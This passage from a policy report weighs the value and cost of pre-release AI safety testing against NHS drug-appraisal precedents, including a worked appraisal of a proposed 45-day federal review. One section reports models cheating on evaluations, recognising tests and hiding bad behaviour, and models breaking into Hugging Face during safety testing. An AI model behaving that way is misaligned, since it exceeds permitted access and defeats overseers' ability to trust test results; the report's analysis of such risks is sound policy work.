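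A test is also worth more when responding to its result is cheap. If the developer could make a flagged model safe for $1.5 billion, even the test that catches 20 per cent would be worth about $47 million. Repairs can be the bottleneck, however. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) describes a company whose evaluation programme produced findings every fortnight for five months, while its engineers changed the live system only three times. Repairs may have been scarcer than information, or the company may have been saving up changes for a few large updates.

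### When to act without waiting for a test

Kaivanto (2025), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, uses signal detection theory to work out how strong the evidence must be before a regulator intervenes:

**Evidence needed = (chance safe ÷ chance dangerous) × (extra cost of wrongly holding back ÷ extra cost of wrongly releasing)**

The strength of evidence is how many times more likely a result is if the model is dangerous than if it is safe. In the example, the strength needed is 49 × 3/47, or about 3.1. A flag from the better test has a strength of 7, because it catches 70 per cent of dangerous models and flags 10 per cent of safe ones. A flag from the weaker test has a strength of only 2.

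If the test gives a score, the regulator can also choose which scores count as bad. If scores for safe and dangerous models follow bell curves of the same width, the better test would be most valuable with a slightly stricter definition of a bad result. It would then catch 61 per cent of dangerous models and flag 6 per cent of safe ones, raising its value to $0.39 billion. The weaker test would be worth about $1 million if the regulator reacted only to the most extreme scores.

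When one kind of mistake costs far more than the other, the regulator shouldn't wait for evidence. If the disaster would cost $5 trillion, the evidence needed to justify holding a model back falls to about 0.03, and the regulator should hold back even a model that passed the better test. A test with 10 per cent false alarms would have to catch more than 97 per cent of dangerous models before a pass could justify release. If the disaster would cost $50 billion but the chance of danger is 0.1 per cent, the evidence needed rises to about 64, and the regulator should allow release without waiting. Kaivanto calls the first case a red light and the second a green light. Between them is an amber light, where the best policy is to wait and monitor.

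Kaivanto argues that this reconciles two principles that campaigners treat as opposites. Under the weak precautionary principle, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective protection. Under the weak innovation principle, regulators should count what people lose when a rule blocks an innovation. Both fit the same calculation because the first guards against wrongly releasing a model and the second against wrongly holding one back. The stronger forms can't be combined because each rules out trading off one kind of loss against the other.

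The calculation may also explain why the debate is so polarised. Someone who thinks the tests can't tell safe models from dangerous ones will decide based only on which mistake they expect to do more harm, whatever the test results. Kaivanto accepts that interest groups will dispute every number in the formula. Better tests would reduce disagreement only among people who trust them.

### What the tests cost

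The computing costs of published evaluations are small compared with these benefits. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public comparison of AI agents, spent about $40,000 on 21,730 runs across nine models and nine sets of tasks. Running everything eight times for reliability would cost about $320,000. One evaluation on PaperBench, in which an agent tries to reproduce 20 research papers, costs about $9,500. Even $320,000 is less than a thousandth of the $364 million that the better test is worth in the example.

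These evaluations mostly measure general ability, and their cost is hardest to meet for people outside the large companies. Universities, journalists and public institutes now run out of money before they run out of technical skill, according to Hugging Face. If only developers can afford to repeat the tests enough times, the public has to rely on the companies it wants to check. Sharing the full records of each run would save money, because several groups now pay separately to test the same models on the same tasks.

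The more attempts a test includes, the more likely it is to catch a dangerous model. Suppose a dangerous model misbehaves once in 1,000 attempts, and each attempt is independent. A test of 100 attempts has less than a 10 per cent chance of detecting this, while a test of 1,200 has a 70 per cent chance. A hundred clean attempts are good evidence that the rate is below about 3 per cent, but even a rate below that may be far too high if the misbehaviour is helping someone build a biological weapon. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) argues that safety evaluations are informative, but that a laboratory should work out what a result could establish before running the test. It compares current practice with early drug approvals, which treated the absence of observed harm in small trials as evidence of safety.

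Testers can also miss dangerous abilities by stopping each attempt too soon. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures the length of an attempt in tokens, the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, models solved about 8 per cent of the hacking tasks only when the limit was at least 10 million tokens. Raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the tasks that the best models could complete from an estimated 2 hours or so of skilled human work to roughly 14. In one simulated attack that would take an expert about 20 hours, no model succeeded with fewer than 30 million tokens.

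The extra computing power costs little for a single attempt. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with the security company Irregular, puts the average cost at about $10 per attempt with a 50-million-token limit, and the highest below $60. At that average, the 1,200 attempts above would cost about $12,000 for one task. AISI estimates that a model with a 5 per cent success rate at 2 million tokens might reach 30 per cent at 50 million. If the threshold for a dangerous model were 20 per cent, such a model would pass the short test and fail the long one. But AISI found that success rises by about the same amount each time the limit doubles, so each further gain costs twice as much as the one before. The pattern may not hold outside hacking, and on a set of health questions more computing power made no difference.

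Some of this spending is wasted on repeating questions that testers have already answered. AISI has released software called optstop that stops the repeats once an estimate is precise enough, and AISI's *Optimal stopping* reports that it saved 57 to 97 per cent of planned runs without affecting the scores. Those savings came from public tests of skills such as mathematics, where a model usually succeeds or fails quite often. They would probably be smaller for rare dangerous behaviour, because the software needs more data when success rates fall below 1 per cent.

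### Too little time, and models that recognise tests

Evaluators are often short of time and access as well as money. Some told Axios (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*) that they now get days with a model before release instead of weeks. Several testers may share one connection to the model with a cap on use, so they can't run thousands of long attempts. Companies give access voluntarily, and Lawrence Chan, a former researcher at the evaluator METR, said that testers therefore have to stay on good terms with them.

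New tests can also be expensive to build. The head of the testing company EquiStamp told Axios that a harder hacking test would need unpublished software flaws. Each can cost $50,000 to $100,000, partly because the Russian and North Korean governments also bid for them. A test with 20 of them would cost $1 million to $2 million before anyone ran it, and it would lose value as soon as the flaws became public.

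Waiting for test results is expensive. If every day of testing cost the public $25 million, a two-week test worth $364 million would lose $350 million of that value to the delay. But a one-week test can be worse than either the full test or no test. If it catches fewer than 31 per cent of dangerous models, the public waits a week and gains nothing. A legislature that requires testing should therefore guarantee enough time and access, and an appraiser should count the other work that evaluators give up to do the testing.

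More time and money won't fix a test that the model can recognise. Chan told Axios that models increasingly cheat on evaluations and learn when someone is evaluating them, so testers have to guess how a model would behave when it doesn't think anyone is watching. If half of dangerous models recognise the better test and behave well during it, the test catches 35 per cent of them instead of 70. Its value then falls from $364 million to $35 million, and it has no value if more than about 55 per cent recognise it.

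Repeating a test doesn't help catch a model that recognises it and hides bad behaviour, because a model that recognises the test once will probably do so every time. The models most likely to do this may also be the most dangerous, since hiding bad behaviour takes ability and a reason to hide it. A clean result is therefore better evidence of safety for a less capable model than for a more capable one. Nobody knows what share of dangerous models would recognise a given test, so an appraiser can only show how the value of testing changes as that share rises.

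Models can also cause harm before release. Axios reported that OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, the AI platform, during safety testing. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing company Apollo Research, argues that a capable model with bad goals could cause harm during training or internal tests. Earlier testing would help, but a rule that only requires tests before public release would not make developers do it.

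### Only in research and managed access

Health appraisers can do more than approve or reject a drug. NICE can recommend a drug "only in research", so that patients get it only within a properly designed study. The University of York's *When should NICE restrict access to new drugs* called this option underused. NICE can also allow managed access, in which the NHS provides a promising drug for a limited time while collecting more evidence.

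Claxton, Palmer and Longworth (2016) explain in *A Comprehensive Algorithm for Approval of Health Technologies* that the choice between approving a drug and restricting it to research depends on the value of better evidence and the value of access now. Suppose a trial would produce evidence worth 5,000 QALYs to later patients, and immediate access would give today's patients 2,000. If the trial can continue after approval, NICE should approve the drug and collect the evidence. If approval would end the trial because nobody would risk joining the untreated group, restricting the drug to research is better by 3,000 QALYs.

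An AI developer could give a model only to outside researchers or security teams, much as some drugs are used only in research, or sell it widely for a fixed period while collecting reports of harm. A temporary wide release suits dangers that appear in ordinary use and that the developer can still reverse. It is a poor way to learn whether a model can help build a weapon, because the developer might find out only through an attack.

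### The record of the Cancer Drugs Fund

England's Cancer Drugs Fund has tried paying for drugs with no plan to gather evidence about them, and paying on condition that evidence is gathered. The government set it up in 2010 to pay for cancer drugs that the NHS did not routinely provide. By March 2015 it had spent £968 million and approved treatment for more than 74,000 patients, according to the National Audit Office's *Investigation into the Cancer Drugs Fund*. The auditors couldn't tell whether patients had lived longer, because nobody had collected the data. In the last two years of that period, the fund overspent its budget by 35 per cent.

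*Do patient access schemes for high-cost cancer drugs deliver value to society?* (Aggarwal, Fojo and colleagues, 2017) examined the 47 uses of drugs that England's Cancer Drugs Fund covered in January 2015. Only 18 had evidence of longer survival, with a median gain of 3.1 months, and NICE had already rejected 26 because they cost too much for their benefit. The fund later dropped 24 of the 47. The London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine's *England's Cancer Drugs Fund 'failed to deliver meaningful value'* quotes Ajay Aggarwal saying that 18 of those 24 decisions rested on evidence older than the fund. So the fund spent several years paying to learn what was already known, with money that could have bought other care.

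The government reformed the fund in 2016 and had NICE decide which drugs enter it. According to *EMA and NICE Appraisal Processes for Cancer Drugs*, a drug must have "plausible potential" to win routine funding, and NICE reappraises it once more data are available, usually within two years. The fund has a fixed budget of £340 million a year, and Pharmaceutical Technology reports that companies repay any overspend. This protects the rest of the NHS from the cost of drugs that fall short of expectations.

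The new version collects evidence, but it is less clear how much difference the evidence makes. In *Bridging the Uncertainty*, Afsardeir counted 24 drugs that NICE reappraised between February 2022 and March 2025. NICE recommended 23 of them. It narrowed the approved use of five drugs and widened that of one. The median time from entering the fund to routine funding was 43.6 months, almost twice as long as usually planned.

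A 96 per cent approval rate could mean that NICE chose the right drugs, or that withdrawing a drug from patients is so difficult that NICE would do it only if the evidence were very bad. Either way, if the final decision would nearly always be yes, waiting for the data has little value, and most of the benefit comes from finding out which patients should get the drug.

Preliminary work by NICE staff suggests that the data often fail to settle the original questions. Okediji, Austin and colleagues, in *Does Participation in the UK Cancer Drugs Fund Resolve Uncertainty*, looked at 12 drugs that entered the fund with a total of 30 named uncertainties. By reappraisal, the fund had fully resolved 37 per cent of these and partly resolved 17 per cent, leaving almost half unresolved. The sample is small, and some of those questions may not have affected the decision.

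NICE has also collected evidence that it barely used. *Improving the use of real-world evidence from managed access* (Claire, Adam and colleagues, 2025) found that the cost calculation in appraisals rarely included the NHS's own data on these patients, even when it could have. Patients in ordinary care often had shorter survival than those in the trials. Analysts redid the calculation for a group of appraisals and judged that the NHS data would probably have influenced the committee in five of 11. They had mostly picked appraisals where the NHS data seemed to differ from the trials, so the share across all drugs is probably lower.

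Fewer drugs have entered the fund since a peak between 2017 and 2019. Paul, Wakefield and colleagues (2025), in *Trends In Uncertainties And Outcomes Following An Assessment Of Cancer Topic Suitability*, link the fall to more flexible pricing deals, which let companies get a drug funded without years of data collection. A large discount reduces the harm from a wrong decision, so there is less need to find out whether it was wrong.

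The United States has a similar arrangement called accelerated approval. *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* estimates that 178,708 patients on Medicare, the public insurance scheme mainly for older people, received cancer drugs early through it up to the end of 2020. About 80 per cent took them for uses that later won full approval, while 17 per cent took them for uses that were later withdrawn, with no confirmed benefit. In 2020 alone, the share for withdrawn uses was 26 per cent.

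### Releasing a model in stages

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2025), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, designed an AI version of managed access. A regulator first decides whether a model can go to everyone or only to a limited number of users. After seeing what happens, it either approves the full release or makes the developer withdraw the model.

The best size for the first stage of a release depends on the "information benefit-cost ratio", which is the expected benefit per person of learning about the model divided by the expected harm of giving it to one more person now. Suppose there are 100 million potential users, a release to 1 million would certainly reveal the harms, and the chance of revealing them with fewer users is proportional to the square root of the number of users. With a ratio of 0.01, the best first stage has 250,000 users and a 50 per cent chance of revealing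 the harms. Doubling the ratio quadruples the first stage to 1 million.

Developers would choose a larger first stage than is best for the public, because they count only a small part of the harm to others and tend to be more optimistic about it. Making them pay for harm afterwards doesn't fully correct this, because an optimistic developer expects to pay little and a company can't pay more than it has. A tax set in advance could work if the regulator knew what the developer believed, but developers would have reason to pretend to be pessimistic to pay less. Guerreiro and colleagues therefore prefer direct limits on the number of users, followed by approval or withdrawal.

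The result assumes that harm grows with the number of users and that the regulator can undo the release. These assumptions are reasonable for problems such as fraud or misleading advice. The first fails when one user out of 250,000 could cause the whole disaster, and the second fails when the developer has published the model's files and can't take them back. Limiting the first stage to vetted users would be safer when a single user could cause the disaster, but it would reveal less about what criminals might do.

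Financial regulators use a related tool, the regulatory sandbox, which lets a company try a product on a small scale for a limited time under supervision. Kaivanto sees it as a way to keep the cost of a mistake low enough for an amber light. Neither the surveys of sandboxes that Kaivanto consulted nor the European Union's sandbox rules explicitly included general-purpose models. Kaivanto thinks such models are a poor fit for sandboxes because people can use them for almost anything, so nobody can list the possible harms and estimate their costs. That objection applies less to a narrower trial, such as letting hospitals use a model for one task.

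### Rules and approvals that expire

A legislature could add a sunset clause to a testing requirement, so that the requirement ends on a set date unless the legislature renews it. Supporters of the requirement would then have to show that it works. A regulator could also approve a model for a limited time, and the developer would have to show that the model is safe to have the approval renewed. Kaivanto lists time-limited approval as one way to keep a mistake small.

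The reformed Cancer Drugs Fund still left almost half its questions open, which suggests that such a clause should specify the question to be answered, the data that would answer it and the result that would end the rule. It should also specify who has to use the data.

An AI testing rule can also be worth having and still look useless, a problem that cancer drugs don't have. Suppose a legislature requires the better test for three years, and developers release ten models a year, each with a 2 per cent chance of being dangerous. The test is worth about $11 billion over that period, but there is a 66 per cent chance that it will never catch a dangerous model, and it will wrongly hold back about three safe ones. At the sunset review, the rule would most likely appear to have only delayed harmless products.

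A review that judged rules by how many dangerous models they caught would therefore tend to end good rules. Evaluators could instead measure a test's accuracy by training some models to behave dangerously, mixing them with safe ones and checking how many the testers find. With 100 planted models, they could easily tell a test that catches 70 per cent from one that catches 20 per cent. The planted models might be easier to detect than a model that hides its behaviour on its own, so the result would be an upper limit on the test's accuracy.

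## A worked appraisal of a 45-day review before release

On 29 September 2026 Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, asked the US Senate to pass a bill that would give federal reviewers access to frontier models at least 45 days before release. The bill is called the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026 (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). Warner used unanimous consent, a procedure that fails if any senator objects, and Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, objected. An appraiser can take the bill through each step, but has to invent several of the inputs.

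### What the bill would require

Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) describes a bill that would create an AI Safety Board inside the Commerce Department to set enforceable technical standards and security controls. The bill would require frontier developers to write safety plans, give the board 45 days of access, and report incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if national security were under imminent threat. Cruz said the bill gave the board and the department too much authority, and he wanted a role for independent judges.

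News reports of the bill don't define a frontier developer, but Senator Warner's earlier bill, from July, may be a guide. It covers any model that performs well at tasks that seriously endanger national security, the economy or public health, or that someone could modify to do so (Senator Warner's office, 2026). That definition would include small but dangerous models that a computing threshold would miss, but a developer might not know its model was covered until somebody had tested it.

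It is also unclear what reviewers could do about a bad test result. The July bill gave the National Security Agency (NSA) access to models but no say over their release. According to King & Spalding's *From voluntary engagement to mandatory access*, developers would not have needed approval or had to fix problems the tests found. The September bill's enforceable standards might let the board stop a model that failed them, so an appraiser should assess the review both with and without that power.

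The alternatives differ mainly in how many models have to wait. PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026) puts the wait in the July bill at 21 days. Under the FRONTIER Act, a House bill, the Commerce Secretary could issue an emergency order suspending an individual model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, even if only its developer was using it (Representative Trahan's office, *Frontier Act section by section*, 2026). A provisional order would expire after 45 days, a limit unrelated to Warner's 45-day review. Cruz is also working on a rival bill. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) describes a draft under which the government could block an unsafe model and the developer could challenge the decision in federal court.

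### What would happen without it

Some developers already show the government their models early. President Trump's Executive Order 14409 set up a voluntary scheme for companies to submit models for cybersecurity testing up to 30 days before release. Outsiders cannot easily tell how much testing this involves. Fortune (2026) reported in August that the administration had finished the framework without disclosing its contents or when companies would start using it.

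Some releases have also been delayed or restricted without a legal waiting period. In June 2026 OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners at the government's request, according to the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank. In September OpenAI postponed GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns, according to The News International's *Tech CEOs meet Trump as AI slowdown calls intensify* (2026). If the government would have held back one release in four for 45 days without the bill, the bill would cause only three-quarters of the delay that a simple count suggests, and anything reviewers found in that fourth release would count less as a benefit of the bill.

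The bill's requirements for safety plans and incident reports overlap with the California, New York and Illinois laws that AEI describes, so most of the new cost and benefit would come from the access period.

### The yearly cost

Suppose the industry releases four frontier models a year, each worth $20 billion a year more to the public than its predecessor, and each review costs $25 million in computing power, secure facilities and staff other than the evaluators. These figures are illustrative.

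**Yearly cost = releases × (added days ÷ 365 × extra yearly value + direct cost)**

If the review adds all 45 days to the time before release, the delay costs about $2.5 billion per model, and the yearly cost is about $10 billion. If the reviewers work while the developer runs tests it would have run anyway, the review delays nothing and costs $0.1 billion a year.

Four reviews would use up the $100 million a year that the draft House bill discussed by LawAI would give the federal testing centre. But if release is delayed, raising the cost of each review to $100 million adds only 3 per cent to the total yearly cost.

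Four releases a year is probably too low, given that OpenAI alone had two launches planned between June and September. But the cost of delay depends on the total improvement in a year, not the number of releases. Delaying eight releases worth $10 billion a year each would cost the same as delaying four worth $20 billion each, though it would require twice as many reviews.

These calculations assume that developers can keep using a model internally and building its successor while they wait, because the reported access period applies only to release. If work on the successor also had to wait, the delays to the first year's four models would cost about $25 billion.

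### Three thresholds

The table converts $10 billion into lives using the value of a statistical life, the income loss that Broughel and Viscusi estimate leads to one death, and the cost of saving a life through an effective charity. The last two columns show how much the review would have to lower the yearly probability of a disaster to break even.

| Cost per death | Lives equivalent to $10 billion | Disaster kills 1 million | Disaster kills all 340 million Americans |
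|---|---|---|---|
| $14.2 million | 700 | 1 in 1,400 | 1 in 480,000 |
| $108.5 million | 92 | 1 in 11,000 | 1 in 3.7 million |
| $5,000 | 2 million | Cannot pass | 1 in 170 |

Most of this cost falls on the people who wait for a better model, so the first row is the right one for it. The second row is only a check that the review wouldn't cause more deaths than it prevented.

The $5,000 row does not apply to a senator's decision, because cancelling the review would not send any money to a charity. At that threshold, the review would not be justified even if a disaster that killed a million people were certain.

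### Which input decides the result

The next table changes one input at a time. Each row uses the $14.2 million value and a disaster that kills a million people unless it lists a different figure.

| Change | Yearly cost | Reduction needed in yearly probability |
|---|---|---|
| None (all 45 days added) | $10.0 billion | 1 in 1,400 |
| 21 days added | $4.7 billion | 1 in 3,000 |
| 15 days added | $3.4 billion | 1 in 4,200 |
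| No days added | $0.1 billion | 1 in 140,000 |
| Each release worth $5 billion a year | $2.6 billion | 1 in 5,500 |
| Each release worth $100 billion a year | $49 billion | 1 in 290 |
| Disaster kills 10,000 | $10.0 billion | 1 in 14 |
| Disaster kills 340 million | $10.0 billion | 1 in 480,000 |

The size of the disaster changes the answer most, by a factor of 34,000 between the last two rows. Larger disasters are probably less likely, so a committee has to compare each required reduction with the chance of that disaster.

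If the yearly risk of extinction is about 1 in 20,000, as the superforecasters' estimate implies, a review that delayed release by 45 days would break even by removing about 4 per cent of that risk, counting only American deaths. On Yann LeCun's much lower estimate, the review's costs would exceed its benefits even if it removed all of the risk.

If the review adds no delay, it needs to remove only 0.04 per cent of the risk the superforecasters estimate, or about 1.5 per cent of LeCun's upper limit, before counting the evaluators' time. Two people whose estimates of the danger differ by a factor of forty could then both support it. The added delay is the first input to settle, because it changes the cost a hundredfold and a legislature can control it by how it writes the rule.

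The value of a new model matters to the appraisal only if the review delays its release. Two people who value a new model at $100 billion and $5 billion a year will disagree strongly about a 45-day wait, but hardly at all about a review that runs alongside other testing.

### Adding an estimate of the benefit

The committee has a break-even figure, but someone still has to judge whether the review could reach it. Suppose, again with invented figures, that without a review new releases bring a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of a disaster that kills a million people. Reviewers catch 70 per cent of dangerous models and wrongly flag 10 per cent of safe ones, like the better test in the earlier example. The board can't block a release, and developers act on half of its warnings by spending three months fixing the model.

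The review then prevents 1,000 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 350 expected deaths a year. Acting on false alarms delays one safe model by three months every five years, which costs about $1 billion a year, equivalent to about 70 lives a year.

Evaluators' time has its own opportunity cost. If each review takes 40 evaluator-weeks, four reviews take 160. The imaginary testing centre with 200 evaluator-weeks would have to drop everything except its tests of whether models help people make biological weapons. If the reviews didn't repeat the dropped tests, the centre would lose work that prevented 160 expected deaths.

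| Expected deaths per year | All 45 days added | No days added |
|---|---|---|
| Prevented by the review | 350 | 350 |
| Equivalent of the delay | −695 | 0 |
| Equivalent of direct costs | −7 | −7 |
| Equivalent of false alarms | −70 | −70 |
| Evaluators' other work | −160 | −160 |
| Net | −582 | 113 |

When the review adds no delay, evaluators' time is the largest cost, more than twenty times the direct cost. With these inputs, the review is worthwhile only if it delays release by no more than about seven days. If the board could make developers act on every warning, the benefit and the cost of false alarms would both double, and the review would be worthwhile with a delay of up to 25 days.

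The result also depends on whether the board has enough reviewers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) discusses another federal proposal, which requires an evaluator to test a model before release but doesn't let it block the model. The developer can go ahead if the evaluator misses a deadline. The paper concludes that such a requirement is binding only to the extent that the evaluator has the capacity to do the tests. If Warner's reviews were understaffed and caught 30 per cent of dangerous models instead of 70, they would prevent 150 expected deaths, for a net loss of about 87 lives even with no added delay.

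The July bill would fine a company at least $100,000 for each day that a model stayed on sale without the required access. A model worth $20 billion a year is worth about $55 million a day, and a developer that kept a tenth of that would earn $5.5 million a day. Selling the model 21 days early would earn the developer about $115 million, while a full year of minimum fines would total $36.5 million. The developer would therefore profit from breaking the rule unless the fine was well above the minimum.

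A review could also add danger. The July bill called for each model's weights, the files that contain the trained model, and each extra copy could be stolen. If the extra copies raised the yearly chance of the million-death disaster by 1 in 100,000, they would cause 10 expected deaths, which is small compared with the 350 in the example but more than the direct cost.

### Common errors

The same loss can easily be counted twice. A developer might report that a 45-day wait costs it $500 million in sales and ask the committee to add this to the $2.5 billion lost for each release. But the $2.5 billion is what the model would have been worth to customers before subtracting what they pay, so it already includes those sales.

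Ignoring voluntary testing overstates both the costs and the benefits of the mandate. If all developers already give reviewers 30 days, the mandate adds at most 15 days and costs about $3.4 billion a year. Its benefits then include only what reviewers find because of the extra days or because developers can no longer withdraw access.

The break-even figure is also easy to mistake for an estimate of the benefit. A staff member might write that the review "reduces the risk by 1 in 1,400", when the calculation shows only that it would have to do so to break even. Multiplying 1 in 1,400 by a million deaths gives about 700 lives, which matches the cost because the appraiser derived the figure from the cost. A committee that made this mistake would find that every rule breaks even exactly.

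A fourth error is to compare the reduction needed per release with a yearly estimate of the danger. The 1 in 1,400 covers a year with four releases, so each release needs a reduction of only about 1 in 5,700, and the mismatch would make the review look four times easier to justify than it is.

### What a committee could conclude

With these inputs, a committee should support the review if it runs alongside the developer's own tests and reject it if it adds all 45 days. If the committee considers the two cases equally likely, the average result would be a loss of about 235 lives a year, and the committee should reject the bill as it stands.

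The committee could do better by first finding out which case applies. It could then adopt the review only if it helped, for an expected gain of about 56 lives a year, worth roughly $0.8 billion. Gathering the evidence would cost very little by comparison. The committee could ask each developer when each of its last few models was ready, when government testers first had access to it, and when it was released. Developers that oppose the bill would have a reason to say their models were ready early, so the committee should ask for internal records made before the bill appeared.

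The committee could also amend the bill to reduce the delay. One amendment could start the 45 days when reviewers receive a nearly finished version of the model, as long as the developer resubmits it after any change that could make it more dangerous. This would bring the review closer to the no-delay column, but reviewers might miss a danger that appeared in the last weeks of training. Another amendment could let the developer release the model as soon as reviewers finish.

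A developer could also sell the model to vetted customers during the review, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6. If those customers gained a third of the model's usual value, the yearly cost would fall from $10 billion to about $6.7 billion. With the earlier inputs, that is still too high, so even with these sales a full 45-day wait isn't justified unless the review prevents more deaths than the example assumes.

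If some delay is unavoidable, the committee should compare 45 days with the July bill's 21 days before comparing it with no delay. The extra 24 days cost $5.3 billion a year, equivalent to about 370 lives, which is a greater loss than the whole review prevents in the example. Warner would therefore need to explain what reviewers could find in the fifth and sixth weeks that they couldn't find in the first three. They might make longer attempts at difficult hacking tasks, but AISI's experiments suggest that more computing power would provide much of the same benefit without the extra days.

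The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders cost less because they delay only models suspected of being dangerous. One 45-day suspension every five years would cost about $0.5 billion a year. But an order depends on somebody finding the danger first, and a review with early access is one of the few ways the government could find it. A committee might therefore get the best value by combining the two, so that reviewers work alongside every developer's tests and can delay only the models that worry them.

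## Who sets the threshold and how it comes under pressure

The result of the worked appraisal depended partly on the $14.2 million that American regulators assign to preventing a death. Someone has to choose such a figure, and anyone who loses by it has a reason to get it changed. NICE's range, for example, stayed at £20,000 to £30,000 per QALY for more than 20 years until the British government raised it as part of a trade deal.

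### The UK–US medicines deal

On 1 December 2025 the government announced that British medicines would enter the United States free of tariffs for at least three years. In return, Britain would pay more for new medicines. The science department (DSIT, 2026) told a parliamentary committee that the deal required two changes to NICE's methods. The threshold range would rise to £25,000 to £35,000 per QALY, and NICE would adopt a new "value set", the table that converts patients' answers about their health into a quality-of-life score.

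NICE (2025) forecast that the higher range would let it recommend three to five more medicines a year. It was already recommending 91 per cent of those it evaluated, or around 70 a year. In July Murray (2026), the Health Secretary, reported nine approvals since April that would have been unlikely under the old range. That is well above the forecast, but NICE had paused borderline appraisals until the new range took effect, so some of the nine probably came from a backlog.

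Ministers had no power to set the range, so they amended the regulations that govern NICE to give themselves that power. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Changes to NICE regulations* (2026) summarises 203 responses to its consultation. Many respondents feared political interference, and 76 per cent opposed freeing NICE from its duty to consult when it carries out a minister's direction. Of the businesses that replied, 62 per cent opposed limiting the new power to the threshold, apparently because many wanted ministers to control more of NICE's methods. The government went ahead with its proposals, and the power took effect on 24 March 2026.

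The department justified the power by calling the threshold a matter of public policy. That is fair for a policy threshold, but a minister's direction can't change what NHS money achieves elsewhere. The new range only changes how much health the NHS may give up for each medicine.

Parliament had no published estimate of that loss. The UK government's impact assessment of the regulations did not quantify their effects, on the grounds that only a later direction would have any. Officials had estimated the cost of the deal, but a minister said in a written answer that there were no current plans to publish the analysis (Ahmed, 2026, *Life Sciences*). A committee of both Houses warned that the regulations made "unusual or unexpected use of the enabling power", according to the UK Parliament's record. The regulations still took effect, under a procedure that needs no vote.

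### The estimate of 229,000 deaths

*Health costs of the UK-US trade deal on pharmaceuticals* (Cross, Claxton and Hill, July 2026) estimated that the deal would cause about 229,000 excess deaths by 2036. Karl Claxton had earlier led the research that estimated the NHS threshold at £12,936.

Cross and colleagues counted both the higher range and a government promise to raise spending on new medicines from 0.3 to at least 0.6 per cent of GDP by 2036. They assumed that the economy would grow by 1.5 per cent a year and that the share would have stayed at 0.3 per cent without the deal. On those assumptions, the English NHS would pay an extra £1.3 billion in 2028 and £8.8 billion in 2036, or £44.7 billion in total. They used research on how NHS spending affects death rates to estimate how many people would die if the NHS found the money by cutting other care. They also expect the additional illness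 to raise social care costs by £118 million for every £1 billion diverted, which brings the total to 291,000 deaths.

The published figures are not quite consistent. Dividing £44.7 billion by 229,000 gives about £195,000 per death, but elsewhere the article gives the cost of preventing a death as £153,000. At that cost, £44.7 billion would correspond to about 290,000 deaths before counting social care.

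A more serious problem is that the estimate leaves out the health benefits of new medicines. *Will the UK–US pharmaceuticals deal really cause 229,000 excess deaths?* makes this criticism. The table gives a rough calculation of how much the omission matters, assuming that the whole £44.7 billion is spent on one kind of purchase.

| What the extra money buys | Net QALYs if other care costs £15,000 per QALY | Net QALYs if other care costs £30,000 per QALY |
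|---|---|---|
| Higher prices for medicines the NHS would have bought anyway | −3.0 million | −1.5 million |
| Additional medicines at £35,000 per QALY | −1.7 million | −0.2 million |
| Additional medicines at £25,000 per QALY | −1.2 million | +0.3 million |

At the health department's figure of £15,000, counting the benefits therefore shrinks the loss by up to 60 per cent but doesn't remove it. The critics add that medicine prices often fall by more than 90 per cent when a patent runs out, and that without the deal companies might launch some drugs late in Britain, or not at all. Both effects would improve the results for later years.

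The critics also applied the method to the pay of resident doctors (hospital doctors below consultant level), which rose by 35.2 per cent over four years. They estimated that the rise would cost £15 billion to £18 billion more by 2036 than the government had funded. At £153,000 per death, and with social care included, that implies 110,000 to 130,000 deaths. They see this as a sign that the method makes any big spending commitment look as deadly as a pandemic. But an unfunded pay rise does take money from other care, so the estimate is at least as good a reason to count the opportunity cost of pay.

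Murray disputes the baseline in the letter. Spending on new medicines has risen over time, so some of the increase would have happened without a deal. If the share would have reached 0.4 per cent of GDP by 2036 anyway, the extra cost that year falls by a third, to about £5.9 billion.

The Association of the British Pharmaceutical Industry (ABPI) argues that the deal takes nothing from other patients. According to its *Time to emphasise the economics in health economics*, the government would not otherwise have spent this money on the NHS, and the investment the deal attracts could be worth more than the medicines cost. The claim that the money is new to the NHS looks wrong for the next few years because, as Murray acknowledges, the government finalised the deal after it had settled the NHS budget. Murray puts the cost at about £1 billion over the current spending period. Later budgets could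 include new money, but then taxpayers or other public services would bear the loss.

Murray refused to publish the modelling for later years, partly because publishing it could weaken the government in negotiations. In September the chairs of six parliamentary committees asked the National Audit Office to investigate, according to pharmaphorum's *MPs seek probe into UK-US pharma deal's impact on NHS*.

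The deal's benefit to Britain may also have shrunk. Cross and colleagues note that a US Supreme Court ruling cut the proposed tariff from 100 to 10 per cent. They put medical exports to the United States at £5 billion a year, so a 10 per cent tariff would come to £500 million a year, less than half the cost they estimate for 2028. Murray also credits the deal with new investment and protection from American pricing policy. Still, the tariff promise covers three years, while the spending promise lasts until 2036.

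### Exceptions for very rare diseases

NICE has applied a much higher threshold to drugs for very rare diseases since before the deal. Charlton (2021) explains in *Does NICE apply the rule of rescue* that NICE generally accepts up to £100,000 per QALY for these drugs, and up to £300,000 if patients gain a great deal. If other care produces a QALY for £5,000 to £15,000, each QALY gained at these limits displaces between 6 and 60 elsewhere. At £30,000, the most favourable assumption, it displaces about 3 to 10, so the exception still loses more health than it gains.

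By 2021 NICE had recommended all 13 drugs it had appraised under this scheme. One of them, for children with an inherited bone disease, cost £113,000 to £150,000 per QALY. If every £15,000 spent displaces one QALY elsewhere, that drug displaces 7.5 to 10 QALYs for each one gained.

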